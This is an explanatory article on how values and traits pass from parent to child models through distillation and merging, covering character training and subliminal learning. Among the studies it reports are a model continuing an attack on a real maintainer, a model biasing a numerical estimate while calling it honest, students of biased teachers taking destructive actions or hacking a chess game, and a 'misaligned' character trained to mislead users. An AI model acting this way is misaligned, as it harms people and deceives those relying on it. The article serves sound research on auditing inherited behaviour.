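# Checking which values carry over when AI models are merged or distilled

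## How models are merged and distilled, and what it means to check their values

Distillation and merging are two ways to make a new AI model from existing ones. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In merging, they take the weights of several models (the billions of numbers that determine how each model turns input into output) and combine them arithmetically into a new set. Both methods cost far less than training a model from scratch, and developers use them mainly to transfer skills. For example, they might want a small model that solves mathematics problems nearly as well as a large one, or a model that solves them in Japanese.

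A model may also tend to refuse certain requests, prefer cautious advice to bold advice, or lean to one side of a political question. Someone who makes a child model from one or more parents will often want to know which of these tendencies it inherited along with the skills. A parent may have had a trait worth keeping, such as care with dangerous requests, or a trait that nobody had noticed. Nobody can read the answer directly from the weights, so most checks compare how parent and child behave, and their reliability depends heavily on how well that comparison is set up.

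### Distillation

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. The classical form of distillation works on these probabilities directly. It trains the student to bring down the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

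D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) · log( q(a) / p(a) )

Here q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, p(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the next word must be "yes" or "no", and the teacher gives "no" a probability of 0.9 while the student gives each word 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the divergence, averaged over many positions in many texts.

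This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and companies that sell access to a model often provide only its text. So developers often have the teacher answer a large set of prompts, then fine-tune the student on the answers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller, selected set of data. The student learns which word the teacher wrote at each position, but gets no direct information about how likely the teacher was to write a different one.

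In both of these forms the student can learn entirely from text that it did not write. In use, it has to continue from its own words, mistakes included, and it can wander into places that no training text ever reached. On-policy distillation is a response to this problem: the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. In the version that *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies as the most common, the teacher scores just the token that the student picked:

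score = log( q(token) / p(token) )

A positive score makes the student more likely to pick that token again in that place, and a negative score makes it less likely. In the yes-or-no case, the student gets about +0.59 for writing "no" and −1.61 for "yes". A higher average score over the student's own picks means a lower reverse KL, which is the KL divergence with the roles of teacher and student swapped.

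The direction of the divergence matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a teacher whose probabilities form two humps and a student that can only form one. With the ordinary divergence, the student spreads across both humps, and with the reverse divergence, it settles near one of them. By the same logic, if a teacher sometimes refuses a kind of request and sometimes helps, a student trained with the reverse divergence might always refuse or always help. This is an extrapolation from a curve-fitting example, not a result about values.

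Song and Zheng also describe a weakness of scoring only the words the student picks. A negative score makes the student less likely to pick a word but doesn't show it a better one, so an alternative that the teacher rates highly and the student almost never picks gets little direct correction. For example, a student that hardly ever begins a refusal produces hardly any refusals for the teacher to reward.

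### Merging

The simplest merge is a weighted average. If θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the full lists of weights of two models with the same architecture, then

θ_merged = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The other basic recipe starts from a base model that the parents share. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis, defines a task vector as the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the weights it started from. The merger adds these differences back to the base, each with its own scale λ:

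τ₁ = θ₁ − θ_base

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

When the scales add up to 1, the base cancels out and the result is the weighted average again. The scales can also have a different sum. If both are 1, the merged model gets both sets of changes at full strength, whereas an even average would give it half of each.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) attributes the success of merging mostly to the parents' shared base. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so two models fine-tuned from one base stay close together, and models with weights between theirs tend to work too. For two parents near the end of their training, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the survey shows that the loss of the even average (its error on the training objective) exceeds the parents' mean loss by at most (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L measures how sharply the loss can curve. Merging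 is therefore safer when the parents are closer together. But the bound covers only overall error, so it doesn't limit how much any particular tendency can change, and averaging two models' weights does not generally average their behaviour.

### Values, and four questions about them

A model's values, or value content, are its stable tendencies to prefer, permit or refuse some outcomes over others, across many situations. This definition leaves open whether the model feels or wants anything. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Value Drifts*, treating values as hidden positions that show only in a model's responses to questions calling for judgement. They asked each model 550 such questions on 11 topics, collected five answers to each, and used GPT-4o to sort the answers into support, neutral and oppose. A model's value on a topic is its average mix of the three.

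Bhatia and colleagues used this measure to track how values changed during training. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. The same model fine-tuned on a different dataset, Alpaca, hardly became more neutral and moved 0.15 towards support. They think the likely reason is that GPT-3.5 itself tended to give neutral, refusal-like answers. If so, fine-tuning on WildChat is a form of distillation that passes on GPT-3.5's reticence. But the two datasets also differ in subject and style, and measuring a model before and after training cannot separate the effects of those differences from the influence of GPT-3.5.

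It helps to split "did the value carry over?" into four questions, which can have different answers for the same child model.

*Presence* asks whether the child shows the tendency at all.

*Fidelity* means that the child model shows a value as strongly as its parent did, and under the same conditions. A student might refuse as often as its teacher but turn away harmless requests and let some dangerous ones through. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls distillation a "lossy projection" because training and testing compare teacher and student on a few measurements, and the two can match on those and still differ on anything unmeasured. One study that Wang cites found that distilled models for computer code had behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that ordinary accuracy tests had missed. That study looked at code rather than values, but a student that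 matches its teacher's score on a values test could likewise differ in ways the test doesn't measure.

*Provenance* is the question of whether the tendency came from the parent rather than from the base model, the prompts in the training data, or the act of training itself. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) shows that resemblance can mislead. It fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling customer-service tasks. On one measure, the student's replies became more like Claude's by 1.36 points, but they also became more like those of DeepSeek R1, which had contributed nothing to the training, by 0.81 points. Good training examples had made the student more fluent in general, and fluent models resemble each other.

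The remedy is to compare against a reference student, which is trained in the same way but from a neutral teacher, usually the same teacher before anyone gave it the trait. Anything the reference student picks up is something that this kind of training produces without the trait. *Imprinting* (2026) found that the students of an unmodified teacher fell between those of its harm-avoiding and harm-accepting versions, as a reference should. A reference is also useful when the teacher and student come from different model families, because data from an ordinary teacher can already shift a student's behaviour. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) therefore compares Gemma students of a modified Qwen teacher with Gemma students of an ordinary Qwen.

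*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) shows how much controls can change an estimate of inheritance in agents, which are models that act through software tools. In one setting, the untouched model opened with a destructive action 1.2% of the time, and the student of a biased teacher did so 35.5% of the time, a difference of about 34 points. A control student without the biased teacher's trait reached 16.4%, and another, which had learned from text in the same format, reached 6.9%. Subtracting these controls instead lowers the estimate to about 19 or 29 points. The training text had taught all the students to commit to an action at once, and some of those actions were destructive. When the models could investigate first without penalty, both controls fell to within two points of the untouched model, but the biased teacher's student stayed 21.7 points above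 it, which shows that some of the behavior was inherited.

*Stability* is whether the tendency survives changes of wording, pressure and further training. Bhatia and colleagues found that the usual next stage after fine-tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, mostly left the values from fine-tuning in place. The two answers in a pair tended to express the same values, so the models learned little about values from them. Training on pairs with clearly contrasting values did change the models' values.

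The design of the test can also change the result. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors* varied the number of harmless options offered alongside the destructive one. With one harmless option, the untouched model chose destruction 77.2% of the time and the student 82.7%, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. With five, the same two models chose it 9.2% and 49.9% of the time, a gap of 40.7 points. A figure for how much of a trait transferred is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the alternatives were.

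### Saying, choosing and doing

Behavioural evidence about a model's values comes from what it says it values, which options it chooses, and what it does during a task. These kinds of evidence often disagree, so they may not measure the same thing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, an October report from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed a security test in simulation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 continued an attack on a software maintainer even in versions where, when asked separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person.

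A model's statements about its values are the easiest evidence to collect and the most sensitive to how one asks. *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that how much a model's stated and revealed preferences differ depends on the question's format.

Choices are closer to actual behaviour, particularly when they have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to carry out the one it picked. When the choice was between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, most models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. Several models also strongly favoured an option because of its position on the page, so the experimenters shuffled the order and corrected for this bias. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment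 and Steering?* (2026), models chose among actions with uncertain outcomes, and the preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

Even so, a model's consistent choices may have no effect on how well it does a task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another. A ranking fitted to some of the choices predicted the rest with 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred work done for a highly ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could recognise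 differences in quality, since work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. The models did respond to plainly harmful causes, for which their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work for no cause, but the finer ranking from the choice test did not carry over to their work.

The opposite failure also occurs. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would give money to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate passed a threshold. In one run, where a figure under 40 million would benefit the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate down to 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. A questionnaire about honesty would not have revealed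 this bias, which was found by comparing two versions of the task that differed only in which side of the threshold helped the good cause. Betley and colleagues caution that a model that shows no bias may be keeping its values out of its answers, or may have no preference about the outcome.

Parent and child models therefore have to be compared on the same kind of evidence. If the teacher showed caution in its choices, the student's answers to a survey about caution don't show whether it inherited that trait. A student that learned from the teacher's conversation may repeat what the teacher says about itself without behaving as the teacher does over a long task.

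### An invented example

The following numbers are made up to show the arithmetic. Four models face the same set of decisions, each a choice between a cautious and a bold option.

| Model | Picks the cautious option |
|---|---|
| Cautious teacher | 75% |
| Student before any distillation | 40% |
| Reference student (neutral teacher) | 52% |
| Cautious teacher's student | 61% |

The student went from 40% to 61%, a gain of 21 points. The reference student went from 40% to 52% without a cautious teacher, so 12 of those points come from this sort of training whoever the teacher is. The student inherited the remaining 9 points from its teacher but still scores 14 points below it, so the tendency carried over only weakly. Comparing the student only before and after training would have attributed all 21 points to the teacher, more than twice the inherited amount.

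The nine-point difference is also small enough to be due to chance. If each model made 200 decisions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two students would be nearly 10 points, so the inherited part could be zero. With 1,000 decisions, the margin shrinks to about 4 points. Neither margin accounts for random variation in training, and measuring that requires training several students of each kind.

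The percentages do not measure stability, and they measure only half of fidelity. A student at 61% might be somewhat cautious on every subject, or as cautious as its teacher about medicine and reckless about money. Breaking the decisions down by subject would show which is true.

### Why the weights do not settle it

A merged model's values are hard to read from its weights, even though those weights are a known sum of its parents' weights, because no single weight represents a value. A network's response to a request depends on many weights acting together, and each of them also affects many other responses. Crisostomi shows that a task vector, taken layer by layer, is approximately low-rank, which means that a few directions account for most of the change. But each direction is a pattern across a whole layer, with no label to show whether it corresponds to a value such as caution.

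Different weights can also produce identical behaviour. If the hidden units in a layer of a simple network are reordered, and the connections into and out of them are reordered to match, the list of weights looks quite different but every output stays the same. Song and Zheng, in the merging survey, count (n!)^L such arrangements for a network with L hidden layers of n units each, which comes to 3,628,800 for a single layer of ten units. Parents and children that share a base model mostly avoid this problem because fine-tuning tends to leave each unit in its original role, so their weights can be compared position by position. Someone still has to find out how the differences in weights affect behaviour.

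Checking a model's values therefore comes back to testing its behaviour, and tests sample only some of the situations a model will meet. Even 550 questions on 11 topics leave out nearly everything that users will ask, and a clean result rules out only what the test could reveal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes eight teachers trained identically except for the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. All eight showed the planted trait in 100% of the screened tests. But when they generated training text for students, the share that passed the experimenters' filter ranged from about 1.5% for one teacher to 96.5% for another.

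## A written character taught to smaller models

Checking a transfer is easiest when a developer deliberately teaches a trait and has written it down, because the student model can be checked against the text. It is harder when traits pass unplanned through ordinary task answers or come from arithmetic on weights. AI companies already shape their assistants' personalities through character training, but they have not published the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built the first open version in *Open Character Training* and used it to teach 11 characters, from poetic to malicious, to three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

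### Writing and teaching the character

Each character starts as a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements that the researchers wrote by hand. The "flourishing" character, which puts the good of humanity first, has the line "I am not afraid to be direct and honest with humans". The "misaligned" character gives plausible advice that leads people astray, and its constitution includes a line about rarely showing open hostility.

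For each statement, the researchers wrote five prompts and Llama 3.3 70B wrote 45 similar ones, which makes about 500 per character. Many seem to have little to do with the trait. For example, one prompt for the sarcastic character is a plain question about why traffic always happens when the user is in a hurry. The researchers also added LIMA, a general set of prompts.

The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answers every prompt with the constitution in its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Those instructions also tell it to act on its traits without mentioning them. The student answers the same prompts with no instructions. In each pair, GLM's answer is labeled "chosen" and the student's "rejected". The training data doesn't include the constitution, so the student has to learn the character from the answers alone.

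The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. For each pair it reduces

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(c) / π₀(c) ) − log( π(r) / π₀(r) ) ] )

Here c and r are the chosen and rejected answers, π is the student's probability of giving an answer, π₀ is that probability before training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant, here 0.1. The bracket is zero before training. The loss falls as the student shifts probability from its old answer towards GLM's.

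Any consistent difference between the two sets of answers can drive this process, including the usual length or vocabulary of GLM's answers. Training a reference student on GLM's answers without a constitution would have separated the effects of these habits from those of the character, but Maiya and colleagues did not do this. Comparing their 11 characters partly makes up for it, because all of them share a teacher and a method. If the sarcastic student differs from the loving one, the difference probably comes from their constitutions and accompanying prompts.

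In the second stage, introspection, the student now gets the constitution in its own system prompt and writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as letters to an earlier version of itself and encyclopedia-style biographies. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on these transcripts, again leaving the constitution out. The student is meant to fill in details that the constitution lacks, and it does. For example, a nonchalant Llama model wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The finished student is harder to check because it invented some of its character. The released models are also small-scale merges, because each stage trains its own adapter (a small set of added weights) and the researchers combine the two.

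### Testing the eleven characters

Maiya and colleagues tested whether each model showed a character without being instructed to. They offered the model two one-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", from a list of 144, and told it to adopt one while answering a real user's message, without saying which. GLM then judged which trait the model had picked. The researchers used 25,000 of these choices to calculate a chess-style rating for every trait.

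The ratings moved in the expected directions. The flourishing and loving students moved away from traits like arrogance, and the misaligned student became more argumentative and less remorseful. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so three different base models ended up with much the same preferences. Some of that convergence could come from their shared teacher, GLM, which was also the judge. Maiya and colleagues warn that relying on models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

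The researchers next tested whether the character would persist when a user tried to talk the model out of it. They added one of eight instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only.", to each of 500 prompts not used in training. A separate classifier then predicted from each answer which of the 11 characters the model had been given. Models given a character only through a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Steering, which pushes a model's internal activations towards a trait while it writes, preserved the character well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained characters were the most recognisable on average, and more so with the introspection stage than without it.

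In a harder version, the original model wrote the first answer of a conversation, out of character, and the trained student had to continue when the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses a character or reports one that is absent, was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma after distillation alone. After introspection it rose to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. Part of the gain may come from practice at longer conversations rather than a deeper character, because the introspection data included ten-turn conversations while the distillation data consisted of single answers.

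The models mostly kept their general ability. The table shows each model's average score, in percent, over the five standard tests that Maiya and colleagues ran on three of the characters.

| Model | Before training | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.3 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 56.0 | 56.6 | 51.5 |

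The misaligned students may not have lost any ability. They score low on factual questions partly because their constitution calls for misleading answers and many of their training examples were subtly wrong. Qwen also got worse on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions. Its score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing character and to 47.4 with the loving one, but a gain of more than ten points on another test offset the loss in its averages. The drop is a problem for a character that is supposed to tell people hard truths.

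These tests are good evidence that a student has picked up its character, but weaker evidence that it follows the character's constitution closely. The classifier only has to tell 11 characters apart, which it can often do from style, and nobody scored the students against their constitutions statement by statement. For the misaligned character, the classifier could even give a more faithful student a lower score, because a saboteur that follows its constitution would hide behind ordinary helpfulness and be harder to recognise. Maiya and colleagues noticed that before the introspection stage, the misaligned student manipulated more subtly than it did afterwards, but also slipped back into ordinary helpfulness more often.

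The test prompts were new but, like the training prompts, they were messages from a user to a chatbot. Maiya and colleagues describe their method as changing manner more than content. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama and its caring, casual, protective, poetic and sarcastic versions all declined, each in its own voice. Testing whether the characters would make different decisions would require a trait with right and wrong choices.

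### A character with right answers

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, chose such a trait. They wanted models to be cautious with their own money and other resources, on the theory that a misaligned AI that dislikes gambles would sooner accept a modest payment for cooperating than risk a rebellion. Their constitutions specify exactly how cautious to be, with a formula for the value of gaining or losing x dollars:

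u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

The agent picks the option with the highest average u. For a coin flip between $100 and nothing, the average is 0.5 × (−0.37) + 0.5 × (−1), or about −0.68, which is the same as u for a guaranteed $38. So the agent should choose a guaranteed $39 over the flip, but choose the flip over a guaranteed $37. It should also choose a 75% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5, so a student that refuses every gamble has failed to learn the character.

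The teacher is the same model as the student, but with the constitution in its system prompt. The student writes answers without the constitution and the teacher scores each token, which is the on-policy distillation described earlier. Because the two share all their weights, the student cannot accidentally pick up a stronger model's habits, as Llama might from GLM. It can learn only how having the constitution in the prompt changes an answer.

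Dhoot and colleagues trained four models on 960 open-ended situations, such as whether to leave a stable job for a less secure one with a 20% raise. To hold out the format of the main test, they excluded two-option menus, lettered choices and tables of probabilities from these prompts, though about nineteen mention a probability in passing. The training still covered the test's subject, since every prompt concerns a decision under uncertainty and the constitution that guides the teacher explains how to choose between gambles. The test therefore shows whether the trait carries over from open-ended advice to explicit bets, which is a real but moderate change from the training prompts.

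The main test presents menus of gambles at medium, high and astronomical stakes, 200 of each, and counts how often the model picks the option that the formula ranks highest. For comparison, Dhoot and colleagues reproduced three methods from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026). Two fine-tune the model on 1,000 worked answers, and one of these replaces 300 of the questions with ones where several options tie for best. The third applies DPO to 600 pairs of cautious and risk-neutral answers. All three train on low-stakes menus in the format of the test, which gives them an advantage.

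| Model | Before training | Best character student | Its teacher | Best of the three baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% | 43% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% | 89% |

Character training clearly beat the baselines on the smaller Gemma model, roughly tied with the best of them on the larger one, and lost on both Qwen models. The comparison somewhat favors character training, because Dhoot and colleagues tried 12 versions of the constitution on each model and the table shows the one that scored highest on this same test. Averaged over all 12 versions, the students score 49%, 77%, 32% and 69%, in the order of the table. Statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than rules for particular situations on all four models, and adding worked examples usually made results worse.

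One control, the reference student, learned an unrelated character, the keeper of a small-town mineral museum, by the same method. It scored 45% for Qwen3.5-9B, 22% for Gemma-4-12B, 22% for Qwen3.8-27B and 19% for Gemma-4-31B. Compared with this control, the cautious constitution raised scores by about 9, 63, 18 and 71 points, respectively. Teaching a risk-seeking character instead lowered scores, to near zero on both Gemma models. This is strong evidence, at least for Gemma, that the students' caution came from the constitution.

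The gains also came late. The best Gemma-4-12B student was at 20% after 4 million tokens of training and at 83% after 8 million, so a check at 4 million would have suggested that the character hardly transfers.

### Speaking and choosing in character

Dhoot and colleagues also gave the models 1,000 statements about risk and asked whether they would say each one. A cautious agent would agree with half, such as a preference for government bonds over stocks, and reject the rest. The researchers also tested the decisions in five new formats: a choice within a longer task, a choice made through a software tool, probabilities given only in words, a budget to divide between a safe option and a gamble, and a set of gambles that the agent ought to accept. The table shows each model before training and its best student after.

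| Model | Answers statements as a cautious agent would | Right choice on menus | Right choice in the four new formats | Accepts good gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73% → 72% | 44% → 54% | 55% → 90% | 100% → 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 51% → 99% | 10% → 86% | 47% → 77% | 100% → 59% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 53% → 97% | 19% → 39% | 28% → 95% | 100% → 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51% → 99% | 14% → 91% | 53% → 75% | 100% → 0% |

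In the new formats, Qwen3.8-27B chose correctly 95% of the time, compared with 50% for the best baseline. Judging by the first two columns alone, it would seem to talk cautiously but still gamble. I suspect the instructions made much of the difference. On the menus, a system prompt instructed every model to think briefly, leave out its calculations and return only a label. The new formats had no such prompt, and the constitution instructs the agent to write out its calculation before choosing. When dividing a budget, this student typically wrote about 2,450 tokens. Its teacher still scored 86% on the menus under the same restrictions, so the student's caution is real but less stable than the teacher's.

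Qwen3.5-9B shows the reverse pattern. Its answers about itself did not change, but it made far better choices in the new formats, so a questionnaire would not have detected the transfer.

Gemma-4-31B has the best score on the menus but is the least faithful of the four. It turned down all 64 good gambles and, when it had a budget to divide, put nothing into the gamble every time, usually in a two-token reply. Its constitution includes the words "I am risk-averse, not timid", and its teacher, with those words in view, accepted every good gamble. The student had apparently learned to play safe, which is the right answer on most of the menus. There had been some sign of this on a separate set of menus designed to catch too much caution, where the student's score fell from 82% to 62%, while the teacher's was 95%.

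The constitution also limits where the caution applies: "My caution applies to my own resources, not everyone else's". It tells the agent to follow a user's own attitude to risk. When the money belonged to a user, Gemma-4-31B's rate of cautious choices rose only slightly, from 21% to 26%, but Gemma-4-12B's rose from 23% to 57%. Dhoot and colleagues count such a rise as successful transfer to a new domain. It could equally be a mistake under the constitution, although the constitution doesn't specify what to do when the user has expressed no preference.

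Training also made all four models more likely to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later, a tendency that no constitution mentions. For the best Qwen3.8-27B student, the rate rose from 33% to 78%. The student trained as the museum keeper reached 53%, so nearly half of that increase came with the training regardless of character. In Gemma-4-31B, the museum keeper's rate did not change, while the cautious student's rose from 7% to 36%, so in that model the impatience does seem to come with the caution. Only a test outside the specification could have found this.

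The gap between what a character says and what it chooses also appears in characters that exist only in a prompt. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, had six models play characters from 40 stories, interviewed the characters along the way and examined 3,846 decisions. The characters' interview answers stayed accurate throughout, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100. But a character's interview score did not predict how much its persona changed its decisions, which the researchers measured by having the model make each decision again without the persona. In about three cases out of four, the model's default choice was already one that the character would accept, and the persona demonstrably changed the outcome in fewer than one in five. The same comparison can be made for a distilled student by running the base model on the same decisions and giving the most weight to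 those where the constitution favors a different choice from the base model's usual one.

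## A preference passed on through lists of numbers

In character training, a student learns from answers that display the character. A student can also pick up a trait from text unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they use a system prompt to tell a teacher model to love owls. They give it a few numbers, ask it to continue the list, and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a student, which is the same model without the prompt, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "owl" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

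### Which traits pass through the numbers

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) ran a broad replication on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B and Ministral-8B, reported in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They gave each teacher a prompt praising one animal, actor or politician, then trained a student on 10,000 filtered lists from that teacher. A reference student trained on lists from the same model without the prompt. They asked every student for its favourite 100 times in each of 50 wordings.

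The effect was largest in Qwen, smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. In one case, Qwen's reference student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student whose teacher loved Trump named him in about 78%. Preferences for politicians passed on significantly more strongly than preferences for animals. But the Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the reference student did. Replacing the numbers with chess moves weakened the effect without removing it. Lists of one-digit numbers, which seem to leave less room for a hidden signal, passed on animal preferences more strongly than lists of three-digit numbers.

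I would not conclude much from the negative cases. All three models trained with the same settings, but Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the best settings differ even between animals. Each trait also had only one set of lists, shared by five students. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed for generating the lists matters much more than the seed for training on them, so a new set of elephant lists might have given a different result.

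Naming an animal more often is also weak evidence of liking it, because a student can inherit the subject of a value without the value itself. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on lists from teachers that hated their topic. When asked which animal they love, students of cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of cat-hating teachers did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. When asked which animal they hate, two of the three students of cat-hating teachers almost never named a cat, and the third did so 60% of the time. The attitude did carry over for the colour crimson, which students of crimson-loving teachers named as a favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of crimson-hating teachers.

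Number lists can pass on behaviour as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on its number lists. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names, so a check that never used a woman's name would have missed the behaviour. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at chess against a program it could not beat honestly. Its student tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, against 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers. Transfer was always partial, and in several experiments it was stronger when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text.

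### Why a shared starting point matters

A short derivation shows why the subject of the training data may not matter when teacher and student start from the same weights. Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model, and suppose that giving the teacher its trait changed them by a small amount d. Let f(θ) be a model's outputs on the training prompts when its weights are θ. For small d,

f(θ₀ + d) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jd

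J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes for a small change in each weight. The student starts at θ₀, and training reduces half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. At the start, its outputs fall short of the teacher's by Jd, so one gradient step of size η changes its weights by

Δθ = η JᵀJd

The dot product with d measures how far this step goes in the teacher's direction:

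d · Δθ = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the step cannot move the student backwards along d. The student stays put along d only if Jd = 0, meaning that the trait left the teacher's outputs on these prompts unchanged. Lists of numbers are therefore enough to move the student towards loving owls, provided that loving owls changes the teacher's numbers at all.

A student can move towards its teacher, and even match its output, without ending up with the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2), and the teacher changed only the first weight, so d = (0.1, 0). The teacher's output rises by 0.1. With η = 0.1, the student's first step is (0.01, 0.02), which moves the first weight in the right direction but moves the second, which the teacher did not change, twice as far. If training continues, the student stops at (0.02, 0.04), where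 its output matches the teacher's exactly but its first weight has changed only a fifth as much as the teacher's.

The derivation needs several assumptions:

- Teacher and student share their starting weights. Otherwise, the gap between their outputs includes every other difference between the two models, and the step can point either way along d.
- The change d is small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold.
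- The student matches the teacher's outputs under a squared loss. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, shows that the usual loss on probabilities gives a similar formula. Training on sampled text follows it only on average, with a lot of noise.
- The student takes one plain gradient step. The guarantee doesn't cover a whole training run.

Most owl experiments also give the teacher its trait with a prompt, which doesn't change the weights. The argument then applies only if some small change to the weights would have had much the same effect as the prompt.

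Madl tested the idea on a small image classifier, following a design by Cloud and colleagues. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. A student with the same starting weights then learned, using images of random noise, to match extra teacher outputs that the digit training had not used. The student classified digits well above chance. After training the teacher but before training the student, Madl computed the angle between the student's first update and d. This angle predicted how much of the skill would pass to the student, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

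Language models fit the derivation less well. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that plain gradient descent, which the derivation uses, did not pass on the trait even when the student learned the lists well. Adam, the optimiser that developers normally use, did pass it on. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, which keeps a few weights with very large gradients from drowning out the signal.

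### The dispute over causes

Some researchers have looked for the signal in the text. A divergence token is a position where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. After "412, 53", for instance, a teacher that prefers owls might predict 3 as the most likely digit, while one that prefers cats might predict 7. Schrodi and colleagues found that leaving these positions out of training mostly removed the transfer, and other researchers have since applied the same test to ordinary task answers. Schrodi and colleagues also found evidence against an earlier theory that particular numbers are tied to particular animals, so that making "087" more likely also makes "owl" more likely. Transfer persisted when they trained only on numbers without such ties.

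Blank and colleagues object that this locates the signal without explaining how a few odd digits make a student model prefer owls. They explain the transfer with a steering vector, the fixed direction in which steering pushes a model's activations. They found that the owl prompt acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, almost none of the preference transferred. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Of 16 animals, four had vectors that could not steer the original model at all, and preferences for those four did not transfer.

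Nief and colleagues argue that the whole effect is an artefact of adapters. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and Blank and colleagues report the same for three models. An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions of change it can learn. Transfer was strongest at middling ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, but a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

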